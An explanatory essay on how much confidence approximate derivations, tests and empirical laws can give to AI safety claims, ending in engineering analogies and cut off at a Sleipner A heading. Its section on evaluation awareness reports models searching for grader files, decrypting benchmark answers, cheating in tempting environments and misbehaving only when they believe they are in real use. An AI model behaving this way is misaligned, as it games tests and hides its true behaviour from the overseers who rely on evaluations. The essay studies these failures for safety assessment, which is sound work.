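# How much confidence non-rigorous derivations can lend to claims that an AI system is safe

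## What a safety claim is and what counts as a non-rigorous derivation

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The practice formally began in the British nuclear industry in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026) and has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. AI developers became interested in safety cases around 2024, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety frameworks.

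Most of the evidence in a safety case for an AI system comes from tests, though some could in principle come from mathematical proof. A non-rigorous derivation falls between the two. It is a calculation from stated premises that uses approximations or assumptions nobody has proved to hold for the system. One example is an estimate of how often a network fails, worked out on paper from its weights. Whoever decides whether to release a system has to judge when to rely on such a derivation, and how much. Engineers have long relied on approximate theory, including for bridges and aircraft, but a trained model, unlike a bridge, may exploit any gap between the approximation and the truth.

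### Claim, argument and evidence

The top-level claim in *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) is that the probability of the AI systems causing a catastrophe during a set period of use is below some threshold, for example 0.1%. The developer then splits that claim into narrower ones that somebody could check, such as the claim that nobody will get the model's weights off the company's servers.

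Evidence supports a safety claim only with further premises, which make up the argument. Suppose a model fails every hacking task in a test suite. To conclude that "this model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack", we need more premises, and Clymer and colleagues spell out several: that a model unable to do the test tasks would also be unable to carry out a real attack, that the testers drew out the model's full ability, and that attackers won't find much better methods than the testers did. Feakins and colleagues fault one published framework for leaving out the argument and resting the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack directly on evidence.

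Their larger complaint is that safety cases for the most capable AI systems mostly amount to a report that the developer looked for dangerous behaviour in the finished model and didn't find it. An aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions that engineers made throughout its design, and test flights are only one part of the case for its safety. More tests on a finished model can't supply the part of the case that comes from design, but a theory of what training does to a model might, which is one reason to attempt derivations.

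### Training, generalization and distribution shift

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. It consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. Width is the number of neurons in a layer, and depth is the number of layers. A language model is a neural network that takes in a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every possible next token.

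Training starts from random weights. A formula, the loss, measures how far the network's outputs on the training data are from the desired ones. The computer works out the gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction. Then it does so again, many thousands of times. This is gradient descent:

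$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta^{(t)})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights together, $t$ counts the steps, $L$ is the loss and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of each step. Simon, Kunin and colleagues point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) that an experimenter can record every weight and every gradient. But the process is too complex to calculate exactly, because large models have hundreds of billions of weights and the effect of changing one depends on the values of the others.

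Gradient descent lowers the loss on the training data. A network generalizes if it also does well on inputs outside that data, but it is hard to know in advance how far it will generalize. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, cites a well-known case in which image classifiers recognized cows far more reliably on grass than on a beach. The beach pictures are an example of distribution shift, where the inputs a system receives in use differ from those in its training or testing. In an example closer to safety, Clymer and colleagues point out that users may collectively put more effort into finding jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions) than the testers did. They use the term "black swans" for inputs that cause catastrophic misbehavior and are rare enough for testers to miss but common enough to turn up in use.

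### One small claim and four ways to support it

A modest safety claim might be that a network outputs a certain forbidden token on fewer than one in a million inputs. The claim is incomplete until it specifies which inputs it covers. In this example, they are twenty-token prompts drawn at random from ordinary user traffic.

A proof would deduce the claim from the weights with no gaps. The prover could not check every prompt, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about $10^{94}$ of them. The prover would instead have to bound the network's scores over huge regions of prompts at once, and would also need an exact mathematical description of "ordinary user traffic", which nobody has. Without one, the theorem would have to cover all prompts, which is much more than the claim needs. Researchers have certified networks against small, bounded changes to an input, but Nguyen notes that these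 methods either scale poorly to modern architectures or require a correctness condition that somebody can state precisely. Advocates of "guaranteed safe AI" still want support of this kind.

An approximate derivation might use the forbidden token's score minus the highest score among the other tokens, a gap that varies from prompt to prompt. A network that always outputs the top-scoring token outputs the forbidden one exactly when this gap is above zero. Suppose an analyst calculates from the weights that the gap's average is five standard deviations below zero. The analyst then assumes the gap follows a bell curve, because it depends on many small contributions and sums of such contributions often do. The chance of a gap above zero is then about $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$, or one prompt in 3.5 million, which satisfies the claim by a wide margin.

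This holds provided the bell curve is still accurate five standard deviations out, which nobody has proved. If the curve instead has the same average and standard deviation but tails that shrink exponentially (a Laplace distribution), the chance becomes $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{-5\sqrt{2}}$, or about one prompt in 2,400. Changing that one assumption gives roughly 1,500 times as many failures.

An empirical law would come from measurements of other networks. Suppose a developer measures the forbidden token's frequency in three models, each ten times larger than the last, and finds one in 2,000, then one in 20,000, then one in 200,000. Extending the trend to a model ten times larger again gives one in two million. The best-known laws of this type are neural scaling laws, in which the loss falls as a power of model size, data and compute. They have held over many orders of magnitude. Simon and colleagues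 say that nobody yet knows why, or can reliably predict the exponents in advance. Developers who don't know why a law holds have little warning of where it will stop holding.

A test result is the simplest of the four. It comes from running the network on randomly drawn prompts and counting the failures. If the true failure rate were one in a million or worse, three million random prompts would all pass less than 5% of the time, so three million passes with no failures are decent evidence that the rate is lower. That evidence applies to prompts drawn in the same way, and a change in what users type would weaken it.

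For this claim the test is the sensible choice, since running three million short prompts takes little compute. The derivation becomes attractive when the tolerable rate drops to one in a trillion, or when nobody can sample the inputs that matter. In practice the kinds also mix. The analyst above would probably estimate the average gap by running the network on a sample of prompts, and use theory only to extrapolate from the sample to the far tail.

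### What a derivation may be about

Approximate derivations about neural networks have three rather different subjects, and a result about one is easy to mistake for a result about another.

Some non-rigorous derivations concern training dynamics, the path the weights take during training. For example, suppose that along some direction the loss is quadratic, $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda x^2$, where $\lambda$ measures how sharply it curves. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ turns $x$ into $(1 - \eta\lambda)x$. If $\lambda$ is greater than $2/\eta$, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last, and $x$ grows without limit. Real losses are not exactly quadratic, but in the experiments that Simon and colleagues review, the sharpest curvature of the loss climbs during training until it reaches about $2/\eta$, and then stays close to that value. The quadratic calculation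 gives the right threshold but wrongly predicts that training will diverge. Theorists had to bring back terms that the quadratic leaves out to explain why it doesn't.

Other derivations concern generalization, usually measured as the expected error on fresh inputs. Even a very accurate estimate of that average can be useless for detecting a rare failure. Suppose a network outputs the forbidden token on one prompt in 100,000, ten times the permitted rate, and each failure adds 10 to the loss on that prompt. The failures raise the average loss by only 0.0001, so predicting the loss correctly to three decimal places would not reveal them.

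Derivations about internal structure describe what the trained network contains. For example, experimenters found that late in training, the last hidden layer of networks that classify inputs represents all members of a class by nearly the same point, and the points for different classes are evenly spaced. Theorists later derived this arrangement as the one that minimizes a common loss function with a mild penalty on large weights.

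The position paper *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that data shapes a model's structure, which in turn determines how the model generalizes. It warns that data may look right to the developer and still produce a simplistic and dangerous model, because in the theory the paper draws on, learning can favour a simpler, less accurate solution over a more accurate and complicated one.

In the forbidden token example, suppose the developer deletes the token from all the training data. It is easy to derive that, with the usual loss for language models, every training step then pushes the token's score down on the prompts in that step. This derivation doesn't show whether the score also stays down on prompts unlike those in the data, which depends on how the model generalizes, or whether some mechanism inside the network could still push it up, which depends on the network's structure.

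### Math-like and physics-like theory

The doctoral thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) sorts theories of deep learning into two styles. Math-like theories aim for provable guarantees, such as the convergence of gradient descent, under well-defined assumptions. Their weakness is that these assumptions don't match the networks people actually use. Physics-like theories give up guarantees and use approximate models to explain and predict what experimenters observe.

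Much of Ren's case for the second style is about speed. Convergence proofs often assume that training runs to completion, while practitioners stop early once performance on held-out data is good enough. The methods also keep changing, with many new variants in 2024 and 2025 alone. A 2015 algorithm for training systems by reward came with strong guarantees. Later algorithms based on it for fine-tuning language models dropped more and more of the original assumptions, and many still worked well. By the time someone proves a theorem about one variant, developers may well be using another.

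Physics-like theory has its own ways of catching mistakes, such as checking a formula in extreme cases. The forum essay *thoughts on learning mechanics* gives the example of a formula for a body falling through air, which should describe a dropped rock when the body is extremely dense and a drifting beach ball when it is extremely light. A formula that fails either check is wrong, and no experiment is needed to show it. Simon and colleagues also want quantitative predictions that experiments can refute and an explicit statement of the regime, meaning the range of conditions in which the approximation is accurate. Much of the field rests on the unproved belief that real networks behave like rough, finite versions of infinitely large ones, which they call the Discretization Hypothesis and list as an open problem.

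Simon and colleagues describe the emerging theory as favouring accurate average-case predictions over rigorous worst-case bounds, and they expect it to break down in many small-scale, handcrafted or otherwise special cases. This is a problem for safety claims, which are usually about one particular network and often about its rarest behaviour. The sceptical forum post *Quick Paper Review* argues that such a theory offers no hope of understanding the algorithm inside any given network, let alone of auditing it rigorously. That seems right about most of the theory as it stands, but less obviously right about this style of derivation, since an approximate, experimentally tested calculation need not be limited to averages. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) aim to use methods from physics to address the worst case.

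### What "rigour" covers

A non-rigorous derivation is not necessarily careless, and recent writing on rigour in AI research helps to explain the difference. Nguyen distinguishes conceptual rigour (clear terms), epistemic rigour (sound ways of establishing knowledge, including controlled experiments as well as proofs) and operational rigour (systems that perform reliably in practice). On Nguyen's account, modern AI has relied mostly on operational rigour, with benchmark scores used as a substitute for understanding. Nguyen thinks this may be enough for making systems more capable but not for alignment (getting them to pursue the goals their designers intend), which requires anticipating failures outside the conditions of training.

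*Rigor in AI* (Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2025) divides rigor more finely, into six facets. Its main criticism is that AI researchers tend to recognize only one, the correct use of mathematical and statistical methods. Correct methods can't make up for a bad premise. The paper's example is research that tries to predict character or criminality from photographs of faces. The statistics may be impeccable, but the assumption that faces reveal such things is baseless.

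The bell-curve calculation is called non-rigorous only because one step is unproven. It could still be rigorous in most other senses if the analyst defines the prompts exactly, states the bell-curve assumption openly, checks it as far into the tail as sampling allows, and claims nothing about other prompts. A proof can also fail on these points. For example, a correct theorem about prompts drawn uniformly at random would provide almost no information about the prompts people send, because nearly all random prompts are gibberish.

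## Stating the claim and finding what tests cannot show

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) points out that when a developer calls a new model "safer than its predecessor", the phrase means only that the model scored better on a set of tests somebody built. For other evidence to support or refute a safety claim, the claim has to specify the failure, the inputs, the failure rate and the time period it covers. The forbidden-token claim specifies all of these except the time period. At one failure in a million prompts, a service that handles a billion prompts a day would output the token about 1,000 times a day, which may or may not be tolerable.

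The unit used for a failure rate also matters. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that a reactor's emergency shutdown system sits idle most of the time, so the probability that it fails when called on is more useful than its failure rate per hour. An AI agent can look much safer when its failure rate is given per decision rather than per task. If an agent makes 1,000 decisions in a task and each goes wrong one time in a million, about one task in 1,000 goes wrong.

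### Average-case, rare-event and worst-case claims

The forbidden-token claim also has a weaker and a stronger version. The weaker, average-case version might be that the token scores at least nine points below the best alternative on average. If the gap averages ten points with a standard deviation of two, a test on 400 random prompts would estimate the average to within about 0.2 points, which is more than precise enough to support the claim. A theory of typical behaviour could also support it.

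Those 400 prompts provide almost no support for the rare-event version of the claim, a failure rate below one in a million. Even a network that failed on one prompt in 1,000 would pass all 400 about two times in three. The developer needs either millions of trials or a way to estimate rare failures without sampling them.

The worst-case claim is that no twenty-token prompt produces the token. Testers could refute it with one counterexample, but they can't run enough trials to establish it. Among the $10^{94}$ possible prompts, a failure rate of one in a million would leave $10^{88}$ that trigger the failure, and an attacker needs to find only one. So if attackers can reach a system, a low failure rate on ordinary traffic doesn't show that it is safe from them. The developer has to argue either that no bad input exists or that attackers won't find one with the resources they have.

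### The rule of three

Rare-event claims are the ones for which testing has a simple arithmetic. Suppose a network fails with probability $p$ on each of $N$ independent trials. The chance that it passes all of them is $(1-p)^N$. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5% and take logarithms:

$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad N\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

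The last step uses the approximation $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$, which holds when $p$ is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. With 300 clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. A bound of one in a million requires about three million clean trials, and a single failure among them would raise the bound to roughly 1.6 in a million.

The 95% confidence is a property of the test procedure, in that a network with a failure rate above the bound would complete the tests without a failure less than one time in twenty. The probability that this particular network is safe also depends on what the assessor had reason to believe before testing.

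The rule is easy to misapply even in ordinary laboratory tests. If the program that grades the answers misses half the failures, the true bound is $6/N$. If the testers generate three million prompts from 300 templates, they may have little more than 300 independent trials.

### Failure rates that no test can establish

Many safety requirements are far stricter than one failure in a million. For civil airliners, engineers most often quote a requirement of fewer than $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met this requirement would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. The requirement formally excluded software faults, an exemption they thought unreasonable.

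They then ask what an assessor should believe after watching a system run for $t_0$ hours without failure. For an assessor who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance that the system survives a further $t$ hours is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

so there is an even chance that it lasts as long again as it has lasted already. To give even odds of a billion further hours, the assessor would have to watch a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. The rule of three, applied to hours, demands three billion.

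Starting with an opinion about the system's reliability helps, but the conclusion then depends almost entirely on that opinion. In the simplest version of Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an assessor who initially gives the system even odds of lasting $b$ hours, and then sees it run for $t_0$ hours without failure, gives it even odds of lasting $b + t_0$ hours. A thousand hours of testing without failure can therefore justify a figure of a million hours only if the assessor already gave the system even odds of lasting 999,000 hours.

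Finding and fixing faults doesn't close the gap either, because testers find the common faults first. In one command-and-control system, nearly twelve times as much testing increased the average running time between failures less than fourfold. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so failure-free hours before the fix are poor evidence about the program after it. Similarly, if a developer retrains a model after a failure, the tests passed before retraining are poor evidence about the new model, because a different network passed them.

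Littlewood and Strigini examined the other sources of confidence and found that they offer only modest support. If a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, an assessor with no prior opinion should still allow one chance in twelve that it fails next time. Running several independently written versions of a program side by side helps less than one would hope, because inputs that are hard for one version tend to be hard for the others. (A developer who uses one neural network to monitor another should expect a similar problem.) Combining all this evidence increases confidence, but by much less than the several orders of magnitude required.

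Authorities approve such systems anyway. *Design for Validation* recounts that the British Civil Aviation Authority certified the Airbus A320, which depends on software to fly, although the authority's head of avionics conceded that it could not fully verify that software. Any confidence the authority had beyond the test record must have come from theory about how the system worked and judgement about the people who built it. A claim that an AI agent causes a disaster in fewer than one in a billion long tasks would also rely on theory and judgement, whether or not the developer wrote them down.

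### When inputs in use differ from test inputs

The arithmetic so far depends on the trials resembling real use. Suppose that 0.1% of real prompts are in a language the testers never sampled, and that the network outputs the forbidden token on 1% of those. The overall failure rate is then at least ten in a million, ten times the limit, and three million clean trials in other languages would not reveal it. Littlewood and Strigini had the same difficulty with ordinary software. They knew of no way to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another, because nobody could measure how much "stress" each environment put on the program.

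One remedy is to test on real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the developer removes identifying details from recent user conversations, keeps the beginning of each and has the new model write what comes next. The conversations need to be recent. OpenAI was concerned that older ones would miss current failures, so it had five of its models write new replies in about 100,000 older public conversations and compared the rates of bad behaviour with those in current traffic. But even last month's conversations are with the previous model. Replaying them cannot include requests that nobody has made yet, and people will probably give a more capable model harder and longer tasks.

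### Models that recognize tests

Language models can often tell an evaluation from real use, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and they may act on it. Hobbhahn's *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) reports awareness rates of 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% in later experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. Some models searched the test environment for files with names like "grader.py". Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where a model identified the web-search benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers.

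Recognizing a test is harmless unless it changes the model's behaviour, which it sometimes does, so an assessor needs to check. Hobbhahn reported that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed a model's awareness of being evaluated, and decreased when they added it. According to a passage quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, the evaluation group METR planted fake labels in some of its tasks, and GPT-5 refused more often when a label indicated a test of dangerous hacking ability, but rarely mentioned the label in its final answer.

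*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs in an environment that tempts models to cheat. Adding one line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced the rate to 7%. The same line reduced the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. These results come from a couple of days' work on a single environment, and the author withdrew the post's original title, which had called the model "Very, Very Paranoid".

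Other results from 2026 cast doubt on the idea that models simply behave better when they notice a test. Hsu and Arnesen's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026) compared six models in agent safety evaluations and in comparable real use at OpenAI. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured had a large effect, whose direction depended on whether the stated purpose was true. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarizes work by Knecht and colleagues, who inserted or deleted remarks about being tested in the reasoning of open-weight models and found at most small effects on the models' answers.

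A model's behavior seems to depend more on the purpose it attributes to a test than on whether it recognizes one. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, an open-weight model complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated them as a test of its ability than when it treated them as a test of its limits. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other* reports that Google DeepMind researchers found Gemini took more unethical actions in scenarios it interpreted as puzzles.

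These findings make it unsafe to assume that real behaviour is always worse than tested behaviour, but they don't justify using the rule of three, which needs the failure rate to be the same in testing and real use. Hsu and Arnesen's comparison also concerns overall success rates, and a model could do better on average in real use but still fail badly in a rare situation that occurs only there.

How much awareness of being tested weakens a clean record depends on what the model does when it is unsure whether it is in a test. Suppose a model behaves well whenever it recognizes a test, and otherwise behaves as it would in real use. If it recognizes 43% of three million tests, the other 1.7 million are still informative, and the bound rises only from 1 to about 1.8 in a million. (The 43% is the share of audit transcripts in which Anthropic's investigators judged that awareness had shaped a choice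 by Claude Mythos 5.2. cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little idea of how the behaviour changed.) But *Deployment Awareness* describes a more worrying policy, in which a model behaves well by default and misbehaves only when it is confident that it is in real use. Against such a model, the only informative tests are those it confidently mistakes for real use, and there may be none.

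Developers can't easily measure how many there are. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) counts how often a model says it is in a test, but acknowledges that a model may be aware without saying so. Researchers can instead look for awareness in a network's internal activity, but *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* points out that checking any such indicator requires data from deployment, which the developer was trying to do without.

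### Equal scores from different computations

Whether the obstacle is an extreme failure rate, a new kind of input or a model that recognizes tests, evaluators must infer how the model will behave in untested cases from how it behaved in tested ones. The central argument of *You Are What You Eat*, by Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues, is that test scores cannot justify this inference, because many different settings of the weights fit the training data equally well. Some of these settings solve the problem in different ways and can therefore give different answers on new inputs.

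Two networks might use different methods to judge whether the brackets in a string match. One checks that the numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal. The other reads from left to right and also checks that no bracket closes before it has opened. If every mismatched string in the training and test data has unequal numbers, both networks score 100%, but the counting network wrongly accepts a closing bracket followed by an opening one. More test strings of the same kind would not reveal this difference, but examining the networks' internal computation would. Similarly, an honest model can have the same test record as one that is honest only when it expects somebody to check.

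Theory might help by predicting which solution training will favour. The paper draws on singular learning theory, which studies an idealized learner that weighs up all possible settings of the weights by Bayes' rule. Take a simple solution $s$ and a more complex one $c$, with losses $\ell_s$ and $\ell_c$ and complexities $\lambda_s$ and $\lambda_c$. After $n$ training examples, the learner's odds between them are approximately

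$$\log\frac{P(s)}{P(c)} \approx (\lambda_c - \lambda_s)\log n - (\ell_s - \ell_c)\,n$$

When the losses are equal, the last term vanishes and the odds favor the simple solution, more strongly as the data grows. The bracket data would then tend to produce the counting network, if counting is simpler in the theory's sense. When the complex solution fits slightly better, the odds eventually favor it, but that may take a lot of data. If its loss is lower by 0.001 and its complexity is higher by 10, the odds favor the simple solution until the learner has seen about 117,000 examples.

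Real training is not Bayesian, so the derivation is not rigorous when applied to an actual network. Experiments give it some support. During training, small transformers (the type of network behind language models) first approached a simpler solution and then moved to a more complex one, in the order the formula suggests. Even if the formula is right, it predicts only which solution is more likely, not whether that solution is safe.

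The paper considers the objection that experiment alone will be enough, as it has been for making models more capable. It responds with the example of early steam engines, which engineers built largely by tinkering. As they pushed pressures and temperatures higher, fatal accidents followed, and safety came to require thermodynamics. The analogy is persuasive for systems that will work far outside the conditions of their tests, but much less so for claims like the forbidden-token one, which tests on ordinary traffic can settle.

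Another objection is that nobody will ever understand large networks well enough, so effort should go into safeguards around them. The paper concedes that the understanding safety requires may be out of reach. But how much is needed probably varies a great deal with the claim. To predict how the bracket network will treat new strings, an assessor has to find out whether it counts brackets or tracks their order, but can leave most of its other weights unexplained.

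## How structural engineers rely on approximate theory

Structural engineers routinely approve buildings without knowing exactly what forces act inside them. An engineer working out how a floor load bends a steel beam normally assumes that the steel is uniform and springs back perfectly, that flat cross-sections stay flat as the beam bends, and that its ends are either rigidly fixed or free to turn. None of these assumptions is exactly true. Rolled steel contains stresses left over from cooling, cross-sections warp slightly, and real joints give a little.

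The flat-section assumption causes little error in a long, slender beam, but the assumption about how the ends are held can matter a great deal. Suppose a beam of length $L$ carries a uniform load of $w$ per metre. The bending moment is the turning effect that bends the beam at a given point. If the ends are rigidly fixed, the moment is $wL^2/12$ at the ends and $wL^2/24$ in the middle. If the ends turn freely, the moment is zero there and $wL^2/8$ in the middle, three times the fixed-end value. A real joint behaves somewhere between these two cases, and engineers don't know exactly where.

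### The safe theorem

Engineers can accept this because mild steel is ductile. Past a certain stress, it stretches a long way without breaking and keeps carrying the same force. When a beam's whole cross-section yields, that section acts like a very stiff hinge, which turns but still resists with a constant moment, $M_p$. Parts of the beam with strength to spare then carry any further load. J.F. Baker's group at Cambridge built a theory of design on this behaviour, and Heyman, in *The Failure of Ductile Structures*, judged that after ten years of work the theory was ready for use on steel-framed buildings.

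The central result for a designer is the safe theorem, also called the lower-bound theorem. If an engineer can find any set of internal forces that balances the loads and nowhere exceeds the material's strength, the structure will not collapse under those loads. Even if these are not the forces actually present, the calculated capacity is either correct or too low, as Haukaas (2024) explains in *Plastic Capacity Analysis by Hand*.

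Suppose a beam 4 metres long has a bending strength of $M_p$ = 100 kilonewton-metres, and its end joints are as strong as the beam itself. To balance a load of $w$ kilonewtons per metre, the moment at the ends and the moment in the middle must add up to $wL^2/8$, which here is $2w$. An engineer who assumes the ends turn freely puts the whole $2w$ in the middle and concludes that the beam can carry 50 kilonewtons per metre. One who assumes rigid ends finds that the ends reach their limit at 75. The beam actually collapses at 100, when the ends and the middle are all at full strength, so both answers are safe even though both engineers were wrong about the forces.

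The proof is short. Suppose the structure really collapses at $\lambda_c$ times some reference load, by turning at hinges through angles $\theta_i$, and let $W$ be the work that the reference load does during that movement. The engineer has found moments $M_i$, none larger than $M_p$, that balance $\lambda$ times the reference load. Forces in balance do equal work inside and outside the structure in any small movement, so

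$$\lambda W = \sum_i M_i\,\theta_i \;\le\; \sum_i M_p\,|\theta_i| = \lambda_c W$$

and $\lambda$ cannot exceed $\lambda_c$.

The theorem does not cover brittle materials such as glass, in which the first part to reach its limit breaks and shifts its load to neighbouring parts. *Structural and Stress Analysis* adds that movements must be too small to change how the loads act, which excludes a slender column that bows sideways and buckles. The theorem also doesn't guarantee safety if the engineer's calculated forces fail to balance the loads, or if the engineer has the loads or the strength wrong.

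Engineers can also estimate the collapse load by guessing how the structure will fail. For the beam above, guessing that hinges will form at both ends and one metre from the left-hand end gives 133 kilonewtons per metre, which is a third too high. This method always gives an answer that is correct or too high, because the structure may be able to fail in another way under a smaller load. Similarly, *Reliability of Highly Redundant Plastic Structures* points out that a probability calculation that includes only some of the ways a structure can fail will overestimate its reliability. The paper instead uses the safe theorem to get an estimate that errs low, though it is not very close to the exact value.

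### From safety factors to the reliability index

Engineers traditionally used a single safety factor to allow for weak steel and heavy loads. A factor of 1.5 meant that the calculated strength had to be at least 1.5 times the expected load. That one number had to cover every kind of uncertainty, and structures with the same factor could have very different risks of failure.

Modern codes use a probability calculation to separate these risks. Let the strength $R$ have average $\mu_R$ and standard deviation $\sigma_R$, and let the load $S$ have average $\mu_S$ and standard deviation $\sigma_S$. The structure fails when the load exceeds the strength. If the two are independent, the margin $R - S$ has an average that lies this many standard deviations above zero:

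$$\beta = \frac{\mu_R - \mu_S}{\sqrt{\sigma_R^2 + \sigma_S^2}}$$

This is the reliability index, $\beta$. If strength and load both follow bell curves, the probability of failure is $\Phi(-\beta)$, the area under the standard bell curve more than $\beta$ standard deviations below its centre.

Suppose the strength is 200 ± 20 and the load is 120 ± 15, in any units. The average margin is then 80, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{400 + 225} = 25$, so $\beta$ is 3.2 and the failure probability is about 7 in 10,000. The old-style safety factor is 1.67. If both standard deviations double, the safety factor is still 1.67, but $\beta$ falls to 1.6 and the failure probability rises to about 1 in 18. The forbidden-token estimate was the same kind of calculation, with a $\beta$ of 5.

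BSI's *EN 1990:2002* (2002) is the British edition of the standard that sets the basis for the Eurocodes, Europe's common rules for structural design. It recommends a $\beta$ of at least 3.8 over 50 years for homes and offices, which corresponds to a failure probability of about 7 in 100,000. The recommended minimum is 4.3 for grandstands and concert halls, and 3.3 for farm buildings that people rarely enter. If the load in the example is the heaviest in 50 years, the member's $\beta$ is below all three minimums.

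JCSS's *Target Reliability*, guidance from an international committee on structural safety, considers the cost of extra safety as well as the consequences of failure. Where failure would have large consequences, it suggests a yearly failure probability of about one in a million if safety is cheap to add, but one in 10,000 if it is expensive. It recommends a higher reliability target where a part would fail suddenly, since a slow failure gives people time to get out.

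Designers seldom calculate $\beta$ themselves. They multiply the loads by some factors, divide the strengths by others, and check that the reduced strength still exceeds the increased load. BSI's method for deriving these factors raises the load by $0.7\beta$ standard deviations and lowers the strength by $0.8\beta$ standard deviations. For a target $\beta$ of 3.8, the load in the example becomes about 160 and the strength about 139, so the member fails the check. With the same standard deviation in strength, it would need an average strength of about 221 to pass.

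### Treating the theory's own error as a random factor

The formulas that predict strength are inaccurate, and engineers account for this in their calculations. They break specimens under load, divide each measured strength by the predicted one, and treat the ratio as another random quantity. *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes* (Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen, 2023) uses values in which steel beams in bending are on average 15% stronger than the formula predicts, with a spread of 5%. For foundation piles, the formula is right on average, but the spread is 20%. *Model Uncertainty for Shear Resistance of Reinforced Concrete Beams with Shear Reinforcement* (Sýkora, Holický and Krejsa, 2013) puts the spread at about 25% for one Eurocode formula for shear, the force that tends to slice a beam across.

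Errors of this size can make failure much more likely. Suppose the formula behind the strength of 200 is right on average but has a spread of 10%. The standard deviation of the strength then rises from 20 to about 28, $\beta$ drops from 3.2 to 2.5, and the failure probability becomes about 6 in 1,000, nine times the earlier figure. With a spread of 25%, it would be about 1 in 13. An inaccurate formula can still support a safe design, but the designer has to use more material to compensate.

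This approach requires comparing predictions with experiments on structures like the one in question. It accounts only for the kinds of error that appeared in those experiments.

### Why the computed probabilities are not failure rates

A $\beta$ of 3.8 corresponds to a failure probability of 7 in 100,000, but this is not a forecast of how many buildings will fall down. BSI calls these probabilities "notional" and recommends them for comparing structures and setting the factors in codes. JCSS treats them as degrees of belief, which are at best estimates of real frequencies and are sometimes too high or too low.

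One reason is that the far tails of the distributions are largely a matter of convention. The calculations behind the Eurocode targets used bell curves for variable loads because they are simple, although, according to the standard, other distributions would fit extreme loads better. Another reason is that the calculation leaves out human error. Ren, Terwel and van Gelder (2023), in *Human and organizational factors influencing structural safety*, found many studies that attribute 60–90% of structural failures to it. If the true share were 80%, the total failure rate would be five times the rate from the causes the calculation includes.

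Committees set most of the factors in the Eurocodes mainly to match a long tradition of building that had worked, rather than deriving them from probability theory. When Köhler and colleagues computed $\beta$ for 810 typical design cases, the average under one of the three permitted rules for combining loads was 3.74, close to the target. Individual values ranged from 2.4 to 4.5, so the computed failure probability varied more than 2,000-fold among designs that all followed the same rule. The other two rules gave averages of about 3.5, yet in roughly 20 years of use nobody had reported more failures where they applied.

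That record is reassuring about the buildings, but it is only weak evidence about the accuracy of the computed probabilities. If most failures come from mistakes, a modest difference in $\beta$ would barely change the failure statistics. Engineers can be confident in the codes because structures designed in similar ways have stood for generations, and the theory helps them apply that experience to new designs that are not too different.

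### Tacoma Narrows: an effect missing from the theory

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge, a suspension bridge in Washington State, collapsed on November 7, 1940, in a wind of about 42 miles per hour. Its design fully met the accepted theory of the time, according to the state transportation department's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history*. Engineers of the 1930s thought wind mattered little and lighter, narrower bridges were sound. The Tacoma deck was only 1/72 as wide as the main span was long, a ratio nobody had tried before.

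The designers did not account for how a moving deck changes the wind's force on it. As the deck twisted, the air flowed around it differently and twisted it further. *Observations on Low-Speed Aeroelasticity* (Scanlan, 2002) describes the motion as a self-excited oscillation and rejects the common textbook explanation of simple resonance. An ordinary safety factor is little help against this kind of failure, because once the wind puts more energy into each twist than the structure can absorb, the twisting can grow until something breaks.

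Wind had wrecked several suspension bridges in the nineteenth century, most recently in 1889, but the leading designers blamed the early failures on heavy traffic and poor workmanship. Within months of the collapse, an engineering professor, J.K. Finch, published a list of these failures and remarked that the profession had forgotten them.

Engineers kept the old theory and added wind analysis. The US government now requires a wind-tunnel test of the preliminary design for any bridge built with federal money. Scanlan, writing 62 years after the collapse, knew of no comparable catastrophe since.

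### Sleipner A: errors on both sides of the calculation

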